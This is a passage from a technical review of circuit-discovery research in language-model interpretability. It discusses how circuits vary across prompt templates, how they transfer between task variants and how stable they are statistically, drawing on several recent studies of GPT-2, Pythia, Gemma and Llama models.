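A study that traces thousands of circuits needs some way to summarise them. Franco and colleagues represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In their notation, with circuits c₁ to c_K and a distance d, the representative is

ĉ = argmin over c of Σᵢ d(cᵢ, c)

For example, circuit A might have edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, circuit B edges 1, 2, 3 and 5, and circuit C edges 1, 2, 5 and 6. A and B share three of their five distinct edges, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. B and C also share three of five, so their distance is also 0.4. A and C share only two of six, so their distance is about 0.67.

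| Circuit | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Average to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.40 | – | 0.53 |

The representative is B, a circuit that the method traced on one of the prompts, so other researchers can rerun that prompt and check it. An average over the three circuits could combine edges that never occur together. But B includes more than the circuits have in common, since only edges 1 and 2 occur in all three. The rule will also return a representative for any group of circuits, however different they are, so a representative means little without the average distance. For a Gemma template, it stands for circuits that are hardly more alike than a random selection.

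The representatives for GPT-2 Small led to a specific explanation of the split by name order. In both, head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), a Name Mover Head, attends to the right name, but different signals direct it there. In the BABA representative, which comes from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This won't work in ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first. There, the model appears to rely on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

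The explanation is attractive, but it comes from only two prompts. The ABBA representative is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", which differs from the other prompt in wording as well as in name order. Comparing both orders within one template would separate the effects of wording and name order. Also, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals by summarising texts in which each signal is strong. In a larger automated test, a second model could match the description to such texts reliably better than to random ones for 63% of GPT-2 Small's signals and 31% of Gemma's.

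### Templates in other tasks

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a similar dependence on templates in tasks other than IOI and with a method other than ACC++. Unlike ACC++, this method, CEAP, uses a corrupted prompt. It moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the output's current sensitivity to that activation. The edge's score is the sum of these products. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit.

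For each task, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from several templates and found a circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1. One of the tasks is subject-verb agreement, where a model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

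Some of that separation may come from the task itself. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with "senators", which is several words back. In "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"), it has to agree with "parent", the last word. The corrupted prompts switch these nouns between singular and plural. The model has to carry the noun's number across the sentence in the first prompt, but already has it at the final position in the second. The circuits for these two prompts have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13, so they share only about 160 edges. Both prompts test subject-verb agreement, but it would be surprising if the model used the same edges for both.

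The evidence for IOI is weaker in this study because the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour very well, so we learn less about how the model works by comparing them. Wu and colleagues tried circuits of up to 6,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a fifth of the model's total, and even at that size average faithfulness stayed more than 0.2 from the ideal. Their seven IOI templates are also among the 15 that Franco and colleagues used, so the agreement between the two studies is evidence that the result holds across methods but doesn't show that it holds for new wordings.

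Circuits for different templates sometimes overlap considerably. Wu and colleagues also tested small models trained on computer code on two tasks, including closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For circuits containing about 5% of all edges, the average Jaccard index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the task and model, compared with the 0.03 expected of random circuits.

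### How many circuits a task needs

The two groups of researchers agree that circuits depend on templates, but disagree about what to do next. Franco and colleagues want to keep studying circuits, but with the cluster as the unit of analysis. They argue that the circuits for individual prompts form a few recurring clusters, so a researcher can study a representative of each and explanations can generalise beyond a single prompt.

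Wu and colleagues reply that moving from tasks to templates does not solve the problem. People can express a task in countless ways, and no study can trace them all. A comprehensive circuit for a task may therefore be unattainable. This matters for steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, because an intervention that works on the tested templates could fail on the next one. (Their conclusion is stronger, and says that the results suggest "the impossibility" of comprehensive task circuits.)

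They also see the dependence on templates as a flaw in the models. A person can solve all versions of IOI with one procedure, whereas a model with a separate circuit for each template has stored the same ability several times. If intelligence is partly the ability to compress, such a model is less intelligent than it could be. Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, might merge the circuits. But in the closest comparison between a sparse and a dense model, the circuits for different templates overlapped less in the sparse model on one task (0.31 against 0.37) and equally on the other (0.39 in both models).

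However, an unlimited number of templates does not imply an unlimited number of circuits. If GPT-2 Small really had one mechanism for ABBA and one for BABA, two circuits would cover every new wording. But no list of circuits would ever be complete if each new wording produced a new one, as Pythia's results suggest it might. The argument from countless templates therefore depends on how quickly new clusters appear as researchers add templates. They could measure this by writing new templates after the clustering and checking whether the new circuits are as close to an existing cluster's representative as that cluster's own members are.

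If 15 new templates all fit the known clusters, and they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of templates outside those clusters would be 18%. But there is no list of all possible templates to sample from, and templates written by one researcher tend to resemble one another. Drawing sentences from ordinary text would help, though many would lack the clean structure these methods need. Until someone does this, clusters are a reasonable way to describe the templates already tested, and Wu and colleagues are right to warn against relying on them for new ones.

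The positions may be closer than they look. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which is nearly the same as a circuit cluster. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but researchers would have to find out which prompts belong to it, and Wu and colleagues add that nobody yet has a principled way to do this.

### Evidence of a shared core

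Circuits can differ in most of their parts and still share an important core. If two circuits of 200 edges have only their 50 strongest edges in common, their Jaccard index is 50 / 350 = 0.14, which is low even though the shared edges might account for most of each circuit's effect. In GPT-2, Franco and colleagues compared the signals entering 18 heads of the representative ABBA circuit and 21 heads of the representative BABA circuit, and 11 of these heads occur in both.

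*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. They then built attribution graphs that trace the probe's score instead of the next token's logit, which earlier graphs traced. Such a graph can show how a model recognises an insult even if its next word is harmless.

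For each concept, Palit and colleagues used regression to find the features that best predict the probe's score, then counted how often these features appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. The top features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The rest of the graph varied from prompt to prompt, and they conclude that many different circuits converge on a stable core.

A random feature is a weak baseline, though, because most features are inactive on any given prompt. The way the features were chosen also partly guarantees the result, because a feature active on only one or two prompts can't predict much across a hundred, so the best predictors will tend to be common ones. And a feature can be much more frequent than a random one but still be missing from most graphs. If it appears in 6% of graphs and the random feature in 1%, it is six times as frequent but missing from 94%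 of graphs.

Some individual features have high coverage. One that responds to derogatory language about people's mental capacity appears in roughly half of the toxicity prompts. The most informative sentiment feature appears in 87 of 100 graphs, but it is almost equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text, in this case film reviews. A part that recurs in nearly every graph may therefore reflect the dataset more than the concept. To show that a core is specific to sentiment, researchers could compare its features with others that are equally common in film reviews, and repeat the count on other kinds of text.

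### Different graphs and different computations

Two different graphs can describe the same computation even if they share no core. In GPT-2 Small, head 3.2 of the BABA representative receives almost the same signal at the destination as head 4.7 of the ABBA representative. The Jaccard index counts these heads as different parts, although they may have the same function. Pythia has separate clusters for sentences about "working at" and "commuting to" a place, but the representatives of these two templates largely use the same heads to pass the same kinds of signal. Other pairs of Pythia templates match only weakly, and Franco and colleagues consider these genuinely different variants. The index can also miss a difference in function, since head 9.9 occurs in both GPT-2 representatives but responds to different signals in each.

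The tracing procedure can turn a small difference between prompts into a large difference between circuits. Suppose two earlier heads, P and Q, both contribute to a later head's attention score for "Mary", and the other 13 tokens have a score of 0. On one prompt, P adds 1.1 to the score and Q adds 0.9. ACC++ removes P's signal first, which lowers the attention weight from 0.36 to 0.16. That is below the threshold of 0.18, so the search stops and the circuit contains P but not Q. On another prompt, the contributions are reversed, and the circuit contains Q but not P. These parts of the two circuits do not overlap, although both heads were active on both prompts and did nearly the same thing.

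This is a problem for the claim that models store redundant algorithms, because finding different edges doesn't establish that the algorithms differ. Wu and colleagues themselves distinguish the function a model computes from the algorithm it uses to compute it, and describe matching behaviour as only a crude proxy for a matching algorithm. Palit and colleagues cite work in which structurally distinct circuits perform the same task. Tracing each prompt separately can show that the selected parts vary, and which properties of the prompt they vary with. To find out whether the variation affects function, researchers have to run a circuit traced on one set of prompts on another set.

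## Testing a circuit on prompts it was not found on

In a transfer test, researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts and run it on another set while ablating the rest of the model. If two circuits have different edges but each works on the other's prompts, the differences may not matter much. However, the ablation itself can also produce a high score on new prompts, as it did with the IOI circuit.

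### A circuit that outperformed its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) chose prompts on which the algorithm described by Wang and colleagues should fail. That algorithm discards any repeated name and outputs the one left. The DoubleIO prompts repeat both names: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy ...". The TripleIO prompts add "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would then wrongly answer "John".

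They ran GPT-2 Small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The altered prompts reduce the model's performance but barely affect the circuit's. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference corresponds to the right name being about 24 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 3.4 times for the model.

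Nainani and colleagues traced this advantage to the way they had evaluated the circuit:

1. In the full model, both the second "Mary" and the second "John" can register as repeats. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, divides its attention between them, which weakens the signal against "John".
2. The circuit's repeat-detecting heads receive input only from the second "John", because no other position had much effect on the original prompts.
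3. To evaluate the circuit, researchers mean-ablate every route outside it, including the routes from the second "Mary".
4. Only "John" now registers as a repeat. The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and these copy "Mary".

They call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second occurrence of the subject. The second "John" is always the wrong answer, so the ablation effectively reveals the right one. The original prompts never exposed the problem because they contain only one repeated name.

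When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads, with extra edges from the added words. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". That seems fair as a description of which heads take part, but the original circuit fails to explain the model on these prompts, since it predicts near-perfect performance where the model struggles. A faithfulness of 2.59 is therefore a failed transfer, even though the circuit gives the right answers.

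### Searching for disagreements

Researchers can also search a task's own prompts for cases where the circuit and the full model disagree most, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested pairs of prompts, each made up of an input and a patch input. Activations from the patch input replaced those outside the circuit while the circuit ran on the input. They then listed the pairs for which the circuit's output differed most from the model's.

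In one task, the model continues the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. On one of the worst inputs, the function's arguments are "old", "code", "header", "response", "node" and "sub", and the documentation has just covered "response". The model correctly ranks "node" first, but the circuit's top two predictions are "file" and "line", which are arguments of the function in the patch input. So the part of the model outside the circuit, which should have been irrelevant, determined the circuit's answer.

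Other disagreements between the circuit and the model are harmless. In the greater-than task, a model should complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. On one of the ten worst pairs for this task, the model's top three predictions are 95, 97 and 96, and the circuit's are 95, 99 and 97, all of which are valid. The IOI circuit, by contrast, can fail systematically on some types of ordinary-looking input, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

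Like a case study, a worst case shows that something happens but not how often. A more systematic check is to test the circuit on prompts that the model itself gets wrong, and most datasets already contain some. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that a manually found circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. A circuit found by an automated method reproduced 51.4% in one setting. When a model is usually right, its errors barely affect the average score, so a circuit can score well without reproducing them.

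### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes prompts that a model handles in different ways. Two of their tasks were arithmetic ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects in labelled boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each edge affects the output, averages the estimates over all prompts, and ranks the edges. The top 5% formed the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had these faithfulness scores:

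| Prompts used to find the circuit | On arithmetic | On entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. A reader who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for boxes and sums.

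Averaging effects over a mixture of tasks can select edges that matter to only one of them. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.8 on every arithmetic prompt and none on entity binding. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, which may still put it in the top 5%. Edges that matter only to entity binding can be selected in the same way. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

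All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score of 0.92. The missing 57% must be dispensable, or replaceable by edges from the other task. Two circuits can therefore share less than half their edges and do the same job.

The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and the mixed circuit never scored below 0.46 on either task. The effect doesn't require an equal mixture. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on a mixture with only 30% IOI prompts still achieved 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone. EAP, a cruder method, produced the effect in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it largely captured only one task. Rai and colleagues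 therefore say that the effect can occur without faithfulness revealing it, not that it occurs in every mixture.

Nobody would mix prompts about sums with prompts about boxes by accident. But a model could use several mechanisms across the prompts for a single task, and researchers could not tell this from reading the prompts or rule it out from a circuit's high faithfulness.

### Transfer between versions of a task

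To look for multiple mechanisms within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven for IOI, 17 for entity binding, five for arithmetic and three for sequence completion, in which a model continues a repeated list of names. Some variants change the complexity, such as the number of boxes. Others change the syntax, such as which box the prompt asks about, or the domain, such as using "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it.

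They compared only variants that differ in one respect. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on the two variants, and Dⱼ is the test set of variant j. The shortfall is what researchers lose by using the other variant's circuit instead of variant j's own.

A small shortfall could come from the particular 200 test prompts, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping. They drew two samples of 200 prompts from the test set with replacement and recorded how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The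 median floor was 5.6 percentage points. One pair of variants had a floor of about 122 points, so they excluded that pair.

That left 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
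| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. The pairs are also not independent, because each circuit appears in several of them. For example, eight circuits for eight positions form 28 pairs in each model.

These position variants include the largest shortfall that Rai and colleagues discuss. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one box. On eighth-position prompts in Qwen, the eighth-position circuit scores 0.93, but the first-position circuit scores only 0.27. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table gives 0.80.) The eighth-position circuit scores 1.22 on first-position prompts. This counts as a successful transfer because it exceeds the first-position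 circuit's 0.80, although 1.22 is about as far from the ideal value of 1 as 0.80 is.

The criterion penalises a circuit only for scoring too low, so the IOI circuit's 2.59 on TripleIO would probably have passed. One IOI variant has the same structure as DoubleIO, with an extra sentence that repeats the right name. On these prompts, a circuit that EAP-IG found on ordinary IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small scored 0.61. So the choice of circuit and the method of ablation, as well as the prompts, help explain why the 2022 circuit overshot.

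Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs qualify narrowly, with one direction exceeding the noise floor by two points or less. In a fourth, the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on Qwen's third-position prompts, which counts as a failure because the third-position circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model.

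Three fairly clear cases remain: names against letters in GPT-2 Small and in Llama, and the first against the eighth position in Llama. In GPT-2 Small, using the names circuit on letters loses 27 points and the reverse loses 13, with a noise floor of 4. But switching from names to letters changes more than the vocabulary. In "Person X gave a drink to Person", the word before the answer, "Person", has already occurred before each candidate, so the model could look up what followed it earlier. The original sentence has no such cue, which may be why the circuits differ.

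The noise floor also covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. Finding the circuit again on different prompts would change the circuit. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data had a Jaccard index of just 0.58. Some of the smaller failures might therefore disappear if the circuit were found on a different set of prompts.

### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

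If a dataset might contain several mechanisms, researchers can sort its prompts into groups and then find a circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and tried one version of it:

1. Estimate every edge's effect separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect.
3. Compress each prompt's set to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, and group similar prompts with k-means clustering.
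4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The resulting groups are circuit clusters, like those Franco and colleagues found in IOI. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

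The circuits for these groups were less clear-cut. Different circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the right number of groups, because their automatic rule typically gave ten for datasets with only two or three variants.

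So the method can recover a large difference between mechanisms if researchers already know how many groups to look for. They can't yet use it to determine how many mechanisms a new dataset contains. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, since differently worded prompts could end up in different groups even when the mechanism is the same.

### Common and rare words

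Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, which should not change how a task works. In their main task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. It can do this by copying whatever followed the five words the first time. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, matched word lengths across the bands, and drew each prompt's words from a single band. A fifth, control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. With three separate datasets per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

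ACDC, the method used to find the circuits, tests edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and deletes the edge if the output distribution barely changes. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC may keep only one of them, and, as with ACC++, small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps.

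Most of the apparent difference between circuits from different word-frequency bands was variation between runs, not evidence that models process common and rare words differently. Circuits from different bands had average Jaccard indices between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from different datasets within the same band were hardly more alike, with averages between 0.38 and 0.79. The gap between the within-band and between-band averages was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

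To see which edges matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges present in all five formed a universal core, which on its own achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges present in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model does the task too poorly for a stable estimate.

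They call circuits that differ in structure but not in function "phantom specialisation". As further evidence, they report that the edges specific to each band help on all bands. Adding these edges to the universal core of the largest model raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where they were found and by 73.3 on the others, which is 97% as much. In the smallest model, the gain on the other bands was 81% as large.

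These figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition and says elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing, yet in every model the reported gain equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit. We would expect this if the added edges were everything outside the core, including edges that several bands share. It would then be less surprising that they help on other bands. The result for the shared core doesn't depend on this comparison and is better evidence.

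Whole circuits also transferred well on average, but not equally in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words.

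Another test did not use the circuits. It replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with the residual stream from a prompt in another band. In all models but the smallest, the output followed the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The layers used were mostly near the end of the network, such as layer 23 of 24. The model has probably already found the answer by that point, so the swap shows that the models represent answers in the same format for every band, but it gives less evidence about how they found them.

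### Whole components or single edges

The results of testing a circuit depend on what researchers leave intact. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and the circuit includes two of them. An edge-level evaluation keeps the head's normal activation on those two edges and replaces it on the other 48. A source-level evaluation leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

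In the largest Pythia model, the universal core's accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit appear nearly perfect by restoring the edges the circuit lacks. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation for any comparison between circuits.

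The 85 points apply only to the core. The complete circuits already averaged 88% at the edge level in the same model, so inflation could add at most 12 points. The edge-level score also isn't always the lower one, since Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the IOI circuit's faithfulness. However, the source-level score can't distinguish two circuits that have the same heads but different edges, so researchers can't use it to find out whether the edges matter.

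### Whether the tests could have found a difference

A study that finds no functional difference needs to show that its tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, an artificial task that small transformers have to solve in two different ways. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not answering from the table, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers had therefore established, before looking for any circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

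The usual procedure then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests therefore probably can distinguish circuits. But the control used tiny models and an extreme contrast between attention and MLP layers, so it doesn't show that the procedure would detect two overlapping mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

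The transfer test could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The test found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which were significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think these are a by-product of replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts, because they disappear when the replacement value is zero. But with zeros, circuits in the three largest models hardly work, so there is little left to compare. When activations were replaced with their means, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models rose to between 5 and 7 points. A small effect of word frequency therefore remains possible.

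A replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits transferred broadly between three frequency bands, and only one model's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. On this task, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain. The larger circuits for rare words did not recur, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better in the opposite direction from the original experiment.

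ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. If a model used the same edge at different positions for common and rare words, the transfer test would miss the difference. Position can matter a great deal. S2 Hacking, for example, occurred because the IOI circuit kept input from one occurrence of a name but not from another.

### Whether a different circuit means a different mechanism

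The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the contents of the eighth box in a list may require different steps from finding those of the first. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that identified three interacting mechanisms for entity binding. In their own sequence-completion task, also a form of copying, circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. So changing the prompt seems more likely to change the mechanism when it alters what the model has to work out, though two studies with different models and methods can't establish this as a rule.

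In both studies, the number of edges two circuits shared was a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues found a median Jaccard index of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data gave only 0.58. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three numbers have an index of 0.36, but each scores as well on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit does. The IOI circuits for names and letters in the same model have an index of 0.38, and neither transfers to the other's prompts.

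Structural difference alone is therefore not evidence of a different mechanism. Failure to transfer in both directions is better evidence, but that happened in only seven of 136 pairs, and not always convincingly. The 86 pairs that transfer one way are harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, two distinct mechanisms might overlap, or one circuit might just be better than the other. In GPT-2 Small, the BABA circuit transfers to ABBA prompts, while the ABBA circuit falls 33 points short on BABA prompts, scoring 0.52 against the BABA circuit's 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the split by name order that Franco and colleagues found, because the ABBA circuit scores only 0.59 even on its own prompts. Most of the shortfall arises because the BABA circuit does so well on its own prompts.

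Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a circuit might work on two variants of a task by containing parts of two mechanisms, as the mixed circuit does for arithmetic and entity binding. Researchers could test for this by looking for parts of the circuit that only one variant needs, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues did when they checked their positive control. If removing one set of edges stops the circuit from working on the first variant but not the second, and removing another set does the reverse, the circuit probably contains two mechanisms. If every removal affects both variants about equally, a single mechanism is more plausible.

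## Repeating the analysis on new samples, wordings and settings

Rai and colleagues found circuits on two halves of the same dataset, and the two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, so part of a circuit depends on which prompts are in the dataset. Researchers can measure how large that part is by repeating the whole analysis on new samples and comparing the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three well-known tasks. They argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and that researchers should report its uncertainty, as they would for any other estimate.

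### From prompt pairs to a circuit

The estimate starts with the effect of one edge on one pair of prompts. Let x be a clean prompt, x′ its corrupted version and Y an output measure such as the logit difference. The edge's score is the change in Y when edge e carries its value from x′ while the model runs on x:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

For a fixed pair, this is a definite number that anyone can recalculate. A claim about a task, however, concerns the average over all the pairs that belong to the task:

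μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from a distribution D

Nobody can run every pair in D, so researchers average the scores of n pairs to get an estimate, Ŝ(e). They then have to decide which edges to keep. The simplest rule uses a cut-off t:

C = {e : |Ŝ(e)| ≥ t}

This last step can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the circuit. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and two datasets give these (invented) averages:

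| Edge | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The first circuit contains A and B, and the second contains A and C. No score changed by more than 0.02, yet the circuits share only one of three distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Keeping the two highest-scoring edges instead of using a cut-off would give the same two circuits.

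### How much an edge's effect varies

How often edges cross the cut-off depends partly on how much their scores vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 Small on IOI and greater-than. They did this for only one small model because it takes two model runs per prompt pair for each of 32,491 edges. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When EAP estimated the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that each edge's signal is weak compared with the noise, which makes circuits from a finite sample precarious.

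However, circuits depend on averages, which are much less noisy than single scores. Suppose edge B's true average is 0.21 and its standard deviation is half of that. The average over 100 independent prompts then has a standard error of 0.21 × 0.5 / √100, or about 0.01, and B falls below the cut-off of 0.20 in about 17% of datasets. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, this rises to 32%. With 1,000 prompts, the two figures fall to about 0.1% and 7%. Edge A would practically never drop out. So variation between prompts mostly affects edges near the cut-off, and a larger dataset reduces the problem.

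If an edge's score varies because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, adding prompts makes the average score more precise but doesn't separate the mechanisms. A standard deviation of half the mean could come from such a mixture or from ordinary variation within a single mechanism.

### A hundred resampled datasets

To see what happens to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, and changed the prompts in three ways:

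- **Bootstrap:** they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all.
- **New datasets:** they drew fresh prompts from each task's generator.
- **Paraphrases:** they reworded the prompts, for IOI and greater-than only.

Besides the Jaccard index, they report circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The published averages cover eight combinations of model and task, except those for paraphrases, which cover five. The last two columns below use only those five in every row.

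| What changed | Jaccard, as published | Circuit error, as published | Jaccard, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published average for paraphrasing leaves out subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits do very badly. That omission accounts for nearly all of the large advantage in circuit accuracy that paraphrasing seems to have over new datasets.

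The bootstrap gives the least similar circuits, which is odd because it imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size and so should produce about as much variation as the new datasets. The circuits also differ in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error is 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the conditions probably differ in some other way, such as the size of the datasets. Méloux and colleagues infer that rewording changes the general mechanism less than sampling noise changes individual edges. This comparison is weak evidence for that inference, though it may be true.

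The bootstrap results also vary a great deal between models and tasks. Each cell gives the Jaccard index, with the circuit error in brackets:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

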